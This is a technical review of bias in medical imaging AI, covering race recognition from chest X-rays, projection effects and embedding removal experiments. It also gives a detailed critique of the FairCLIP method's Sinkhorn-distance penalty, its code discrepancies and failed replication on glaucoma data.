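Correcting the labels is the obvious remedy. Removing group information from the model could also help, because the mislabelled group would then benefit from the other groups' correct labels. However, a standard test may not show this benefit, and can even make the change look harmful, if the test set contains the same label errors as the training set. Jones and Glocker prove that when training and test data have the same distribution, removing group information that a model would otherwise use must also remove information that helps predict the test labels.

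### X-ray views and settings

Hospitals usually take chest X-rays from back to front when the patient can stand. Patients too ill to stand often have a front-to-back X-ray in bed, taken with a portable machine. The view changes how the heart and lungs look. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) analysed 112,104 images from ChestX-ray14 and found that abnormal labels were associated with the view. This may be because of the view itself, or because sicker patients are more likely to be X-rayed from front to back.

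If one group has more portable X-rays than another, a model's accuracy can differ between them even if it doesn't use race. Suppose a model detects 90% of ill patients on portable X-rays and 60% on standing ones, whatever their race. If 70% of ill patients in one group have portable X-rays and the rest have standing ones, the model detects 81% of the group's ill patients. If only 40% have portable X-rays in another group, it detects 72%.

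*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings such as the view contribute substantially to a model's ability to recognise race, according to the summary in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026). According to the full title of Lotter's paper, correcting for these settings also reduces bias in underdiagnosis, which matters more for patients than whether a model can recognise race.

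If X-ray views cause a gap, choosing a separate cut-off for each view should narrow it. This would be easier to apply than separate cut-offs by race, because the clinic always knows how it took the X-ray and wouldn't need to record or guess the patient's race.

### Recognising race from a scan

A model can use a demographic shortcut only if the scan contains information about the patient's group. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that scans contain information about race. Networks trained to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays reached AUCs of 94% to 99%, and 91% to 98% on images from other hospitals. The method also worked on chest CT scans (up to 96%) and mammograms (81%). Radiologists generally believe they can't recognise race from such images.

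The researchers found no simple explanation for how the models recognized race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 55%, and disease labels with at most 61%. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 65%. The models still recognized race accurately when the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone density.

They then degraded the images. After a high-pass filter, which keeps fine texture and removes larger shapes, the radiologists on the team could not identify the images as X-rays, but networks could still recognise race from them. Adding noise lowered the AUC to 74–80%, and blurring lowered it to 64–72%. Even with images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, networks did better than guessing. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was nearly as informative as the whole image, so a developer could not hide race by removing a single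 area.

Other types of scan give different results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks recognised age and sex well from heart ultrasound, but recognised race less accurately and did not generalise well to another institution. They seemed to rely on characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that most of the information about race in heart MRI was outside the heart, for example in the fat under the skin. Cropping is therefore a more plausible remedy for heart MRI than for chest X-rays.

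Gichoya and colleagues tested models' ability to recognise race. They suggest that models use this ability in ways that lead to different outcomes for patients, but state that they did not establish any new gaps in diagnostic accuracy.

### Does the diagnosis depend on it?

An embedding can reveal a patient's race even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on race. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and a classifier adds them to get a disease score. Patients with the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4. If patients of one race tend to have a larger first number and patients of another race a larger second number, a probe can identify race by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 2 for the first patient and −2 for the second. The classifier and the probe both use the whole embedding, but only the probe's result differs between the two patients.

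*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a probe could identify Black patients in CheXpert from a disease classifier's embeddings. The AUC was 78%. It was 79% when the classifier had trained only on white patients, and 78% when the embeddings came from a network trained on everyday photographs and no X-rays. Even a network with random weights gave 67%. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model learned about race during medical training, let alone that it uses race to diagnose disease.

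To find the cause of the gaps, Glocker and colleagues trained one model on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, then tested both on CheXpert. Both wrongly labeled 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill white patients "no finding". The share of "no finding" images differs much more by race in MIMIC-CXR (38% for Black patients and 29% for white patients) than in CheXpert (10% and 8%). If the models had learned the gap from these rates, training on MIMIC-CXR should have widened it. The result instead points to differences between the patients in the test set.

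The researchers then resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease rates. The gap for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. Age may partly explain this, since Black patients in these collections were younger on average. But the CheXpert model still detected pleural effusion in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of white patients, and its AUC was 2 points lower for Black patients. Wrong labels, which resampling cannot correct, could explain this remaining gap.

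Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its embeddings clearly separated patients by sex and race, but mostly along different directions from those that separated them by disease. Accuracy on disease hardly changed. They found no strong evidence that the disease classifiers used race, although some statistical tests showed associations between race and the disease scores.

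Foundation models may differ from ordinary disease classifiers. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release on the same team's later study, reports that disease-related features in a chest X-ray foundation model differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen note that these differences were larger than in an ordinary disease classifier.

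### Removing the information

A more direct test is to remove the information about an attribute and see what happens to the diagnosis. Kim, Kim and colleagues did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), using 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR and six models that had not been trained on that dataset. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear model could predict from the attribute, then retrained a linear classifier to detect each of ten findings.

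Sex was the easiest attribute to identify, with an AUC of 94%, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.1 points. Race had an AUC of 83%, and removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.15 points. Heart failure was harder to identify (77%), but removing it caused the largest drop, 1.8 points. Removing age caused a drop of 1.2 points. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the data explained about half the variation in these drops, while the choice of model made no detectable difference.

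A small loss in AUC can still come with a large gap in error rates. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a model that ignores the patient's group has an overall AUC of 82.5% and misses the same share of ill patients in both groups. A model that uses the group raises the AUC to only 84.6%, but misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B. The loss of 0.15 points for race makes a gap that large unlikely, but doesn't rule out a gap of a few percentage points.

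Kim and colleagues also report that removing race barely changed the average racial gap in AUC, from 7.1 points to 7.0. This result is less informative than it seems, because for a linear classifier the removal shifts all scores within a racial group by the same amount, which can't change their order or the group's AUC. Only the retraining could change those. Comparing error rates before and after the removal would be a better test.

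The 7-point gap is the average difference between the best and worst groups for each model and finding, and chance inflates such differences. It does not reflect a consistent disadvantage for one group, since the AUCs of the four racial groups, averaged over models and findings, were within 1.5 points of each other. The removal of race information was also incomplete. A small neural network could still identify race from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 91%.

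*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes a test that also works for less simple shortcuts. It varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether fairness changes with it. The preprocessing experiment by Sutariya and Petersen allows a rough comparison of this kind. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR images after masking everything outside the lungs, cropping to the lungs, or adjusting local contrast. The results on CheXpert were:

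| Preprocessing | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average racial gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 74.2% | 7.8 points |
| Masking | 56.6% | 69.6% | 7.9 points |
| Cropping | 59.3% | 73.8% | 6.8 points |
| Contrast adjustment | 62.4% | 73.8% | 7.1 points |

Masking removed the most information about race but didn't narrow the gap. Contrast adjustment removed none, yet the gap was slightly smaller than without preprocessing. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, but on MIMIC-CXR it slightly widened the gap, from 3.3 to 3.5 points. They don't give margins of error for the gaps, so all these changes could be noise.

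Two papers do link unfairness to demographic shortcuts. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) used photoacoustic tomography, which creates images from the sound that tissue emits when it absorbs light. The researchers varied how much more common a disease was among men in the training data, up to a version in which every ill person was male. They attribute the resulting sex bias to shortcut learning, although the test pool had only 40 cases. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) argues that encoding demographic attributes leads to unfairness in models for X-rays and images of skin and eyes.

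### What text adds

When reports mention a patient's sex or race, a contrastive model can lower its loss by encoding that information. Suppose a batch has 32 scan-report pairs, half of them from women, and every report states the patient's sex. A model that can recognise sex from the scan can rule out about 16 of the 32 reports, which lowers its loss from log 32 (about 3.5) to log 16 (about 2.8). Recognising a disease that half the patients have would lower the loss by the same amount, so the loss does not favour learning the diagnosis over learning the patient's sex.

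As with image classifiers, this does not necessarily affect diagnosis. When Kim and colleagues removed race from CheXzero's embeddings, its diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.13 points. However, CheXzero had trained on the same X-rays, so this is weak evidence about how it would behave on new patients.

The result also may not hold for zero-shot classification, because Kim and colleagues trained their classifiers on disease labels, while a zero-shot classifier gets its weights from the text encoder. If notes about one group mention glaucoma more often, the embedding of "glaucoma" might move closer to that group's images in general. Healthy and ill patients in the group would then all get higher scores, which would change the group's error rates but not its AUC. A linear probe trained on disease labels might not have this bias. Removing demographic details from the notes might not fully prevent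 the bias in zero-shot classification, because the model could still learn the association from the images and diagnoses.

Accuracy could also differ because clinicians write about some groups differently. If reports about one group are shorter or vaguer, or more often leave out a finding, the model has less information to learn from about that group. It might then be worse at matching the group's scans with the right diagnosis, which could lower the group's AUC. Jones and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which software extracts labels less accurately from reports in Spanish than in English. A contrastive model skips the label extraction, but what it learns still depends on what the reports contain or omit.

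These two text problems need different remedies. Rewriting notes could remove explicit mentions of a patient's group, but it could not restore a finding that the clinician never wrote down. To measure the effect of explicit mentions, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same scans, with and without the demographic details in the notes, and compare AUCs and error rates by group. To test for missing findings, radiologists would need to read the scans again and write new reports to the same standard for every group.

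## How does FairCLIP try to make training fair?

FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues introduced with their glaucoma dataset, adds a penalty to CLIP's loss that grows when the similarity between scans and their notes differs between groups. The method does not target a particular cause of unfairness, such as wrong labels or missing findings. Training uses the scans, the notes and each patient's recorded group, but no diagnostic labels, so the penalty cannot measure diagnostic accuracy directly. It can reach its minimum even if the model is much less accurate for one group.

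### One training step

For the version that balances race, the procedure is:

1. Before training, GPT-4 summarises each note in at most 180 characters.
2. At each step, the program draws 32 scan-note pairs from the whole training set and computes the usual CLIP loss from their 32-by-32 similarity matrix.
3. It takes the 32 diagonal entries of the matrix. Each one is a match score, the similarity between a scan and its own note.
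4. It draws 32 more pairs from each racial group (Asian, Black and white) and computes their match scores with the same encoders.
5. It measures the Sinkhorn distance between each group's match scores and those of the main batch.
6. It adds up the three distances, multiplies the sum by a small weight, adds the result to the CLIP loss and adjusts both encoders to lower the total.

With $\lambda$ for the weight, $D_B$ for the match scores in the main batch and $D_{B_a}$ for those of group $a$, the full loss is

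$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{FairCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda \sum_{a} W_\varepsilon\left(D_B, D_{B_a}\right)
$$

where $W_\varepsilon$ is the Sinkhorn distance.

Shortening the notes does not necessarily remove demographic details. The sample summary in Luo and colleagues' diagram of the method begins "68-year-old female". Elhabebe and colleagues criticise FairCLIP for overlooking this source of bias.

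The extra draws are necessary because an ordinary batch contains too few patients from small groups. A batch of 32 has two or three Asian patients on average, and 58% of batches would have nobody who prefers Spanish. But the extra draws come from the same few people. If the training set mirrors the whole dataset, about 119 of its 7,000 patients prefer Spanish. In the version that balances language, each of them would appear in the group batches about 59 times in each of the ten passes through the data. The encoders could learn to equalise the scores of these patients without doing so for new ones.

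About 77% of the patients in the main batch are white, so the penalty for race mostly compares the smaller groups with white patients.

### The Sinkhorn distance

The Sinkhorn distance is based on optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one set of values into another. For two sets of $n$ scores, $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and $q_1,\dots,q_n$, it is

$$
W_\varepsilon = \min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,c(p_i,q_j) + \varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\log\left(n^2\gamma_{ij}\right)\right]
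$$

The table $\gamma$ is a transport plan. Each entry $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total that moves from $p_i$ to $q_j$, and every row and column adds up to $1/n$. The transport cost $c(p_i,q_j)$ of moving between the two values can be, for example, their squared difference. The first sum is therefore the plan's average transport cost.

The second sum is the relative entropy. It is zero when the plan spreads each score evenly over all the scores in the other set, and largest when the plan pairs the scores one to one. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the formula favours spreading.

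Suppose the main batch has match scores of 0.24, 0.30 and 0.36, and a group has 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28. Without the entropy term, the solution is simple. As Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, the cheapest plan for squared differences pairs the lowest score with the lowest, the second with the second, and so on:

| Rank | Main batch | Group | Difference | Squared difference |
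|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Highest | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.0064 |

The average cost is 0.0039. Pairing the two scores of 0.24 would raise it to at least 0.0055 because, although that pair would have zero cost, the remaining scores would have to move further.

Training can reduce this penalty by raising the group's scores towards the scores they are paired with in the main batch, or by lowering the scores in the main batch. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, so it allows a form of levelling down, although the CLIP loss discourages making scans match their own notes less well.

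The entropy term adds $\varepsilon$ times a plan's relative entropy to its average transport cost. Pairing the scores one to one has a relative entropy of log 3, or 1.10, so its total is 0.0039 + 1.10$\varepsilon$. Spreading every score evenly has a relative entropy of zero, so its total is just its average transport cost, which is higher at 0.0071. One-to-one pairing is therefore better when $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 (0.0050 against 0.0071), but even spreading is better when $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 (0.0071 against 0.0149). The best plan usually lies between these two plans.

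*Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) introduced the entropy term mainly for speed. Exact transport is slow to compute for large problems, while the version with entropy only requires repeatedly rescaling the plan's rows and columns, which graphics processors do quickly. FairCLIP hardly needs this speedup because its match scores are single numbers, so sorting them would give the exact answer almost immediately.

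The entropy term also introduces a bias, which Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) analyse in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*. If $\varepsilon$ is very large, the best plan spreads every score evenly across the other set. The distance between the main batch in the example and an exact copy of itself is then 0.0048, but a group whose three scores were all 0.30 would have a distance of only 0.0024. The penalty would therefore be lower for a group whose scores bunch around the average than for one that matches the whole distribution. Feydy and colleagues correct this by subtracting half of each set's distance to itself. FairCLIP's formula does not include this correction.

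### Why not use KL divergence?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more common way to compare two distributions, but Luo and colleagues rejected it because it is not a true metric. Swapping the two distributions can change its value, and it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route can't be longer than a detour.

But the Sinkhorn distance in FairCLIP may not be a true metric either. Cuturi proved symmetry and the triangle inequality for a version that puts a fixed limit on the entropy, though even that version can give a positive distance between identical distributions. FairCLIP instead adds an entropy term to the objective, and Cuturi writes that this form is "not provably a distance".

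The triangle inequality would be useful because FairCLIP compares each group only with the main batch. The replication study *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) states that the penalty is an upper bound on the distance between any two groups. That would follow from the triangle inequality, since two groups that are both close to the batch would have to be close to each other. Without the inequality, the bound is not guaranteed.

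A better reason to avoid KL divergence, given by Feydy and colleagues, is that it ignores how far apart the values are. Suppose the main batch again has scores of 0.24, 0.30 and 0.36. One group has 0.25, 0.31 and 0.37, and another has 0.64, 0.70 and 0.76. Neither group shares any values with the batch, so the KL divergence between the sets of scores is infinite in both cases. The transport cost is 0.0001 for the first group and 0.16 for the second. It also falls steadily as the scores move closer, so training can follow its gradient to bring them together.

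### The weight and the official code

Luo and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 10⁻⁷, which seems far too small for the formula they describe. Match scores lie between −1 and 1, so a squared difference can't exceed 4. The Sinkhorn distance can't exceed 4 either, because spreading the scores evenly is always allowed and adds nothing to the entropy term. For three racial groups, the penalty would add at most 0.0000012 to the loss, while the CLIP loss starts at about 3.5.

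This limit does not apply directly to the published code, because Bakker and colleagues found that it computes something else. Where the paper uses the diagonal of the similarity matrix $M$, the code uses the diagonal of $MM^\top$. The score for scan $i$ is then

$$
(MM^\top)_{ii} = \sum_{j} M_{ij}^2
$$

This is the sum of the scan's squared similarities with every note in the batch, not just its own. If a scan has a similarity of 0.8 with its own note and 0.5 with each of the other 31, the sum is 0.64 + 7.75 = 8.39, and the scan's own note contributes only 8%. The code therefore mostly compares how similar scans are to other patients' notes.

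The code also divides each group's scores by their sum before measuring the distance. This makes scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 identical to scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the penalty doesn't reflect that one group's scores are all half as high as the other's. Bakker and colleagues wrote a second version, A-FairCLIP, that follows the paper's description. It gives the penalty a weight of 0.07, which is 700,000 times the original weight.

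### Equal match scores, unequal diagnoses

Even a perfect implementation of FairCLIP's penalty could make scans match their notes equally well across groups without making diagnoses equally accurate. The penalty depends on how similar a scan is to its own note, while a zero-shot diagnosis depends on whether the scan is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma".

Suppose each of two groups has two ill patients and two healthy ones, with the same match scores in both groups. The columns for each group give the scan's similarity to the glaucoma text minus its similarity to the non-glaucoma text, so a positive number leads to a diagnosis of glaucoma:

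| Patient | Match score, both groups | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.9 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Ill | 0.7 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Healthy | 0.8 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Healthy | 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The transport cost is zero between the two groups' match scores, and also between either group's scores and those of a batch that contains both. Yet the model diagnoses everyone in Group 1 correctly, with an AUC of 100%, while in Group 2 it misses one of the two ill patients and wrongly diagnoses one of the two healthy patients as ill. Three of Group 2's four ill-healthy pairs are in the right order, so its AUC is 75%.

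A scan can match its note well because of details unrelated to the diagnosis. For example, Luo and colleagues reproduce a note about a patient without glaucoma. It mentions a target eye pressure, artificial tears, a follow-up visit and the accuracy of the scribe's notes. An encoder might match a scan to that text through signs of dry eye or age, which would not help it detect glaucoma.

The penalty can also be high when diagnosis is equally accurate for every group. Suppose that in every group, ill patients have a match score of 0.8 and healthy patients 0.6, perhaps because notes about ill patients describe more that is visible in the scan. If 60% of one group and 40% of another are ill, a fifth of one group's scores have to move by 0.2 to match the other group's. The penalty would then push training to remove a difference that comes entirely from disease rates, which is also a problem with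 DPD.

Equalising the diagnostic scores themselves would not solve the problem. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) defines strong demographic parity as giving every group the same distribution of scores, so that the same share of each group gets a positive result at any cut-off. The example already meets this condition, because the differences in both groups are +0.20, +0.10, −0.10 and −0.20, but in Group 2 they belong to the wrong patients.

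A more useful penalty would compare demographic groups separately among ill patients and among healthy patients. If the diagnostic scores had the same distribution across groups in both cases, the groups would have equal AUCs and equal error rates at every cut-off. This penalty would require using the dataset's diagnostic labels during training.

FairCLIP's penalty could still improve diagnosis indirectly if it raises a group's low match scores. Many of the summaries state the diagnosis, so those scores may be low because the image encoder misses signs of glaucoma in that group. However, Bakker and colleagues found that smaller Sinkhorn distances did not reliably lead to fairer diagnoses.

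*Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) modifies FairCLIP by applying the Sinkhorn distance to each group's losses instead of its match scores. A patient's CLIP loss also depends on how similar the scan is to other patients' notes, so it better reflects whether the model can distinguish between patients, but it still doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

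### Balancing several attributes

FairCLIP's penalty covers groups within only one attribute at a time, so Luo and colleagues trained separate models for race, sex, ethnicity and preferred language. A Hispanic woman who prefers Spanish belongs to a group under all four attributes, but a clinic would have to choose which model to use for her. Elhabebe and colleagues argue that this limits the method's practical use.

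One solution would be to treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, but most groups would then have few patients. Three races, two sexes, two ethnicities and three language categories would make 36 groups. Bakker and colleagues report that white, non-Hispanic English speakers make up 74.5% of the dataset, and these patients would fill only two of the groups, one for each sex. The other 34 groups would share about 1,800 training patients, an average of roughly 50 each, and some would probably be empty.

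Bakker and colleagues instead proposed FairCLIP+, which keeps the attributes separate and takes a weighted average of their penalties:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{FairCLIP+}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda \sum_{A} w_A \sum_{a \in A} W_\varepsilon\left(D_B, D_{B_a}\right)
$$

Here $A$ is an attribute, such as race, and $a$ is one of its groups. The weights $w_A$ can't be negative and must add up to 1, so including more attributes doesn't automatically increase the penalty. In their experiments, Bakker and colleagues gave race and sex a weight of ½ each. They gave ethnicity and language a weight of zero because so few patients belong to the smaller groups, so the penalty does not directly protect Hispanic patients or those who prefer Spanish. They also raised $\lambda$ to 10⁻⁵.

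Balancing each attribute separately can miss unfairness to people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Black women and white men all have match scores of 0.6, while Black men and white women all have 0.8. Half of the women score 0.6 and half score 0.8, and the same is true of men, Black patients and white patients. FairCLIP+ would measure no difference by race or sex, even though Black women have lower scores than Black men and white women.

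## Does FairCLIP work?

FairCLIP raised accuracy in its developers' own tests. But two other teams tested it on the same glaucoma data and found lower accuracy in every group with the smaller version of CLIP. A third team, working with chest X-rays, found modest improvements in both accuracy and fairness. Each team trained each model only three times, and results varied so much between runs that many of the differences could be due to chance.

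### The original results

Luo and colleagues compared FairCLIP with plain CLIP, meaning CLIP trained on the same scans and notes without the penalty. They used two sizes of model, ViT-B/16 (150 million parameters) and ViT-L/14 (428 million), and diagnosed the 2,000 test patients by zero-shot classification. FairCLIP had the higher AUC in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. Its effect on the gaps between groups depended on the size of the model. Each cell gives the result for plain CLIP and then for FairCLIP, in percentage points:

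| Attribute | DPD, smaller model | DEOdds, smaller model | DPD, larger model | DEOdds, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15.4 → 6.1 | 15.1 → 10.5 | 10.1 → 17.8 | 10.8 → 18.3 |
| Sex | 4.3 → 0.8 | 10.0 → 3.0 | 2.9 → 5.8 | 4.3 → 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 8.9 → 9.1 | 15.3 → 14.3 | 7.8 → 9.4 | 11.6 → 13.0 |
| Language | 11.1 → 7.3 | 17.0 → 17.2 | 7.6 → 11.6 | 10.8 → 11.1 |

Six of the eight gaps narrowed with the smaller model, but all eight widened with the larger one. Luo and colleagues conclude that FairCLIP significantly improves DPD and DEOdds, but they discuss only figures from the smaller model.

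The AUC results look better and show little sign of levelling down. Only two of the 20 group AUCs fell, by 0.4 points for Hispanic patients in the smaller model and by 1.1 points for patients who prefer a language other than English or Spanish in the larger one. But the eight gains are not independent, because at each size the same three runs of plain CLIP served as the comparison for all four attributes. If those three runs were unlucky, FairCLIP would look better on all four.

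With only three runs per model, the differences could also be due to chance. A standard t-test on the published means and spreads gives a P value of about 0.06 for the largest AUC gain and about 0.12 for the fall in race DPD from 15.4 to 6.1. The evidence for a fall in sex DPD is stronger, with a P value of about 0.01. But the model remained much less accurate for women, with an AUC 7.3 points lower than men's under plain CLIP and 6.7 points lower under FairCLIP.

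In a second test, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned each model end to end to diagnose glaucoma. AUC again rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. DEOdds fell in six of the eight, but DPD rose in six, including for race at both model sizes (from 5.9 to 11.4 and from 7.4 to 8.7). The paper describes FairCLIP as consistently better on both measures for sex, although both were slightly worse with the larger model.

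### The replication

Bakker and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, reran the experiments with the official code and the published settings. They found that the code differed from the paper's formula and also appeared to choose the best version of each model during training by its results on the test set. Researchers normally use a separate validation set for this, because a version chosen on the test set may have done well on those patients by chance, so its score is no longer an independent check. If chance moved the test AUC by about 1 point between passes through the data, the best of ten passes would score about 1.5 points above the average. This could inflate the results of both plain CLIP and FairCLIP, but not necessarily by the same amount.

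After switching to the validation set, Bakker and colleagues found that FairCLIP did worse than plain CLIP for the smaller model, the opposite of the original result. Plain CLIP had an AUC of 70.1%. FairCLIP's was 66.3% when trained to balance race, 65.7% for sex, 65.3% for ethnicity and 64.2% for language. Every group's AUC was lower with FairCLIP. For patients who prefer Spanish, it fell from 62.8% to 50.9%, barely better than guessing.

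DPD and DEOdds rose for race and sex but fell for ethnicity and language. For language, DEOdds fell from 17.4 to 9.3 points, but AUC also dropped for all three language groups. The apparent gain in fairness may not be real, since the spread between runs was about as large as the change.

The larger model showed no clear pattern. FairCLIP's AUC was about 2 points lower than plain CLIP's when it balanced race or sex, about the same for ethnicity, and 1.6 points higher for language. The spread between runs was 1 to 4 points.

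In the replication, models trained to balance race had a larger racial gap than models trained to balance language. The smaller model had a race DPD of 11.8 points when trained to balance race and 6.8 when trained to balance language. For the larger model, the figures were 21.9 and 9.9. If the penalty worked as intended, the model trained to balance race should have the smallest racial gap.

Bakker and colleagues did reproduce the finding that CLIP is less accurate for some groups. Linear probes on the original CLIP gave an AUC of 73.5% for women and 80.1% for men, close to the published figures. They emailed FairCLIP's developers their preliminary results and questions about design choices, but report receiving no response.

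### Correcting and extending the method

A-FairCLIP, the version that follows the paper's formula, did not solve the problem. These are the AUCs for the smaller model:

| Attribute balanced | Plain CLIP | FairCLIP, official code | A-FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70.1% | 66.3% | 59.5% |
| Sex | 70.1% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Ethnicity | 70.1% | 65.3% | 62.2% |
| Language | 70.1% | 64.2% | 71.0% |

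A-FairCLIP roughly matched plain CLIP for sex and language but did much worse for race and ethnicity, where its spread between runs was 5 to 10 points. Bakker and colleagues had tuned its settings on the version that balances sex, which may explain why that version did better. It had the smallest gaps by sex, with a DEOdds of 3.4 points compared with 6.2 for plain CLIP, but the spreads between runs were larger than this difference. A-FairCLIP also used a different learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

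The researchers tried other weights for the penalty, but none improved fairness without a substantial loss of performance. They also replaced the Sinkhorn distance with maximum mean discrepancy, another way to compare two distributions, but this barely changed the distances between groups, even with weights of 200 and 500.

FairCLIP+, which balances race and sex together, had an AUC of 67.8% in the smaller model, higher than FairCLIP's but below plain CLIP's. DPD for race and both gap measures for sex were slightly larger than with plain CLIP, while DEOdds for race was almost the same. The biggest gain was for Hispanic patients, whose AUC rose from 59.8% to 73.2%, although FairCLIP+ gave ethnicity no weight. The test set has only about 80 Hispanic patients, and that AUC varied by about 7 points between runs, so Bakker and colleagues think the improvement for ethnicity is probably noise.

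They also tested the approach on FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race and sex. The task was to predict each person's sex. The photographs had no captions, so the researchers wrote one for each from its labels, stating the person's age, race and sex. They trained on 11,000 images and tested on 10,954, so sampling error is much smaller than in the glaucoma data.

Overall AUC was 98.1% for plain CLIP and 98.2% for both versions with a penalty. Black people had the lowest AUC of any racial group, and balancing race raised it only from 95.0% to 95.3%. Balancing age as well as race left the AUC for children under three, the lowest of any age group, at about 88%. Plain CLIP was already so accurate on this task that there was little room for improvement, and performance at sorting faces by sex is weak evidence about diagnosis. Still, a method that substantially reduced group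 differences should have had a clearer effect on these children.

### Smaller distances without fairer diagnosis

FairCLIP achieved its immediate aim of reducing the Sinkhorn distances. Using the official code's scores on the test set, Bakker and colleagues measured a distance between Asian patients and the whole population of 4,782 for plain CLIP and 29 for the FairCLIP model trained on race. For Black patients, the distance fell from 12,182 to 31. But the same FairCLIP model had a lower AUC than plain CLIP for both groups, and higher DPD and DEOdds for race.

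The contrast is even sharper for FairCLIP+, which reduced the distance for patients who prefer Spanish from 28,872 to 42, while DEOdds for language rose from 17 to 33 points.

The distances also fell for attributes that a model was not trained to balance. Training a model to balance language, for example, reduced the distance for Asian patients to 30. Bakker and colleagues suggest that this happens because the groups overlap. Another possible reason is that similarities can change in ways that shrink the distances without affecting the diagnosis.

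In the earlier example of the official code's scores, a scan with a similarity of 0.8 to its own note and 0.5 to each of 31 others scored 8.39. A second scan with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 would score 5.45, and the squared difference between the scores is 8.6. If every similarity falls by 0.4, the scores become 0.47 and 0.09, and their squared difference is 0.14, about 60 times smaller. The CLIP loss stays the same, because the softmax depends only on differences between similarities. Every diagnosis also stays the same if the similarities to the two diagnostic texts fall by 0.4 too.

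### How small is the penalty?

The published weight of 10⁻⁷ makes the penalty tiny beside the CLIP loss, which starts at about 3.5. The distances that Bakker and colleagues measured for plain CLIP allow an estimate of its size. For race, adding the distances for the three groups and multiplying by the weight gives:

| Scores used | Sum of distances | Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official code | 16,969 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0017 |
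| Paper's formula | 0.31 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00000003 |
| Paper's formula, A-FairCLIP's weight | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.022 |

FairCLIP's fairness penalty is about 1/2,000 of the starting loss with the official code, and about 1/100,000,000 with the paper's formula and the published weight.

This limits how much matching accuracy FairCLIP should lose in exchange for fairness. If training found the lowest possible total loss, a penalty of 0.0017 could raise the CLIP loss by at most 0.0017, because with any larger increase, plain CLIP would have the lower total. The penalty can therefore do little more than favor one solution over another when both match scans with notes almost equally well.

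The small weight could explain why FairCLIP failed to make diagnosis fairer, but not why AUC fell by 4 to 6 points in the replication. If the penalty hardly mattered, FairCLIP and plain CLIP should have performed about the same. The penalty did have an effect despite its small weight, since the distances fell more than a hundredfold for Asian and Black patients. The training algorithm, Adam, adjusts each parameter's step size to the size of its recent gradients, so even a weak penalty can move parameters that the CLIP loss barely depends on.

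The estimate for the official code is also uncertain because it uses distances measured on the test set, while the penalty during training depends on the batch and on the code's division of each group's scores by their sum. Even with a larger weight, A-FairCLIP brought no consistent improvement.

### FairCLIP in other teams' comparisons

Two teams have included FairCLIP as a baseline when testing methods of their own. Elhabebe and colleagues used the glaucoma data and the smaller CLIP model. Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *AdFair-CLIP*, used chest X-rays. The zero-shot results for models trained to balance race can be set beside the earlier ones, again with plain CLIP first:

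| Team | Data | AUC | DPD | DEOdds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Glaucoma | 67.8 → 70.2 | 15.4 → 6.1 | 15.1 → 10.5 |
| Bakker and colleagues | Glaucoma | 70.1 → 66.3 | 8.8 → 11.8 | 12.1 → 14.9 |
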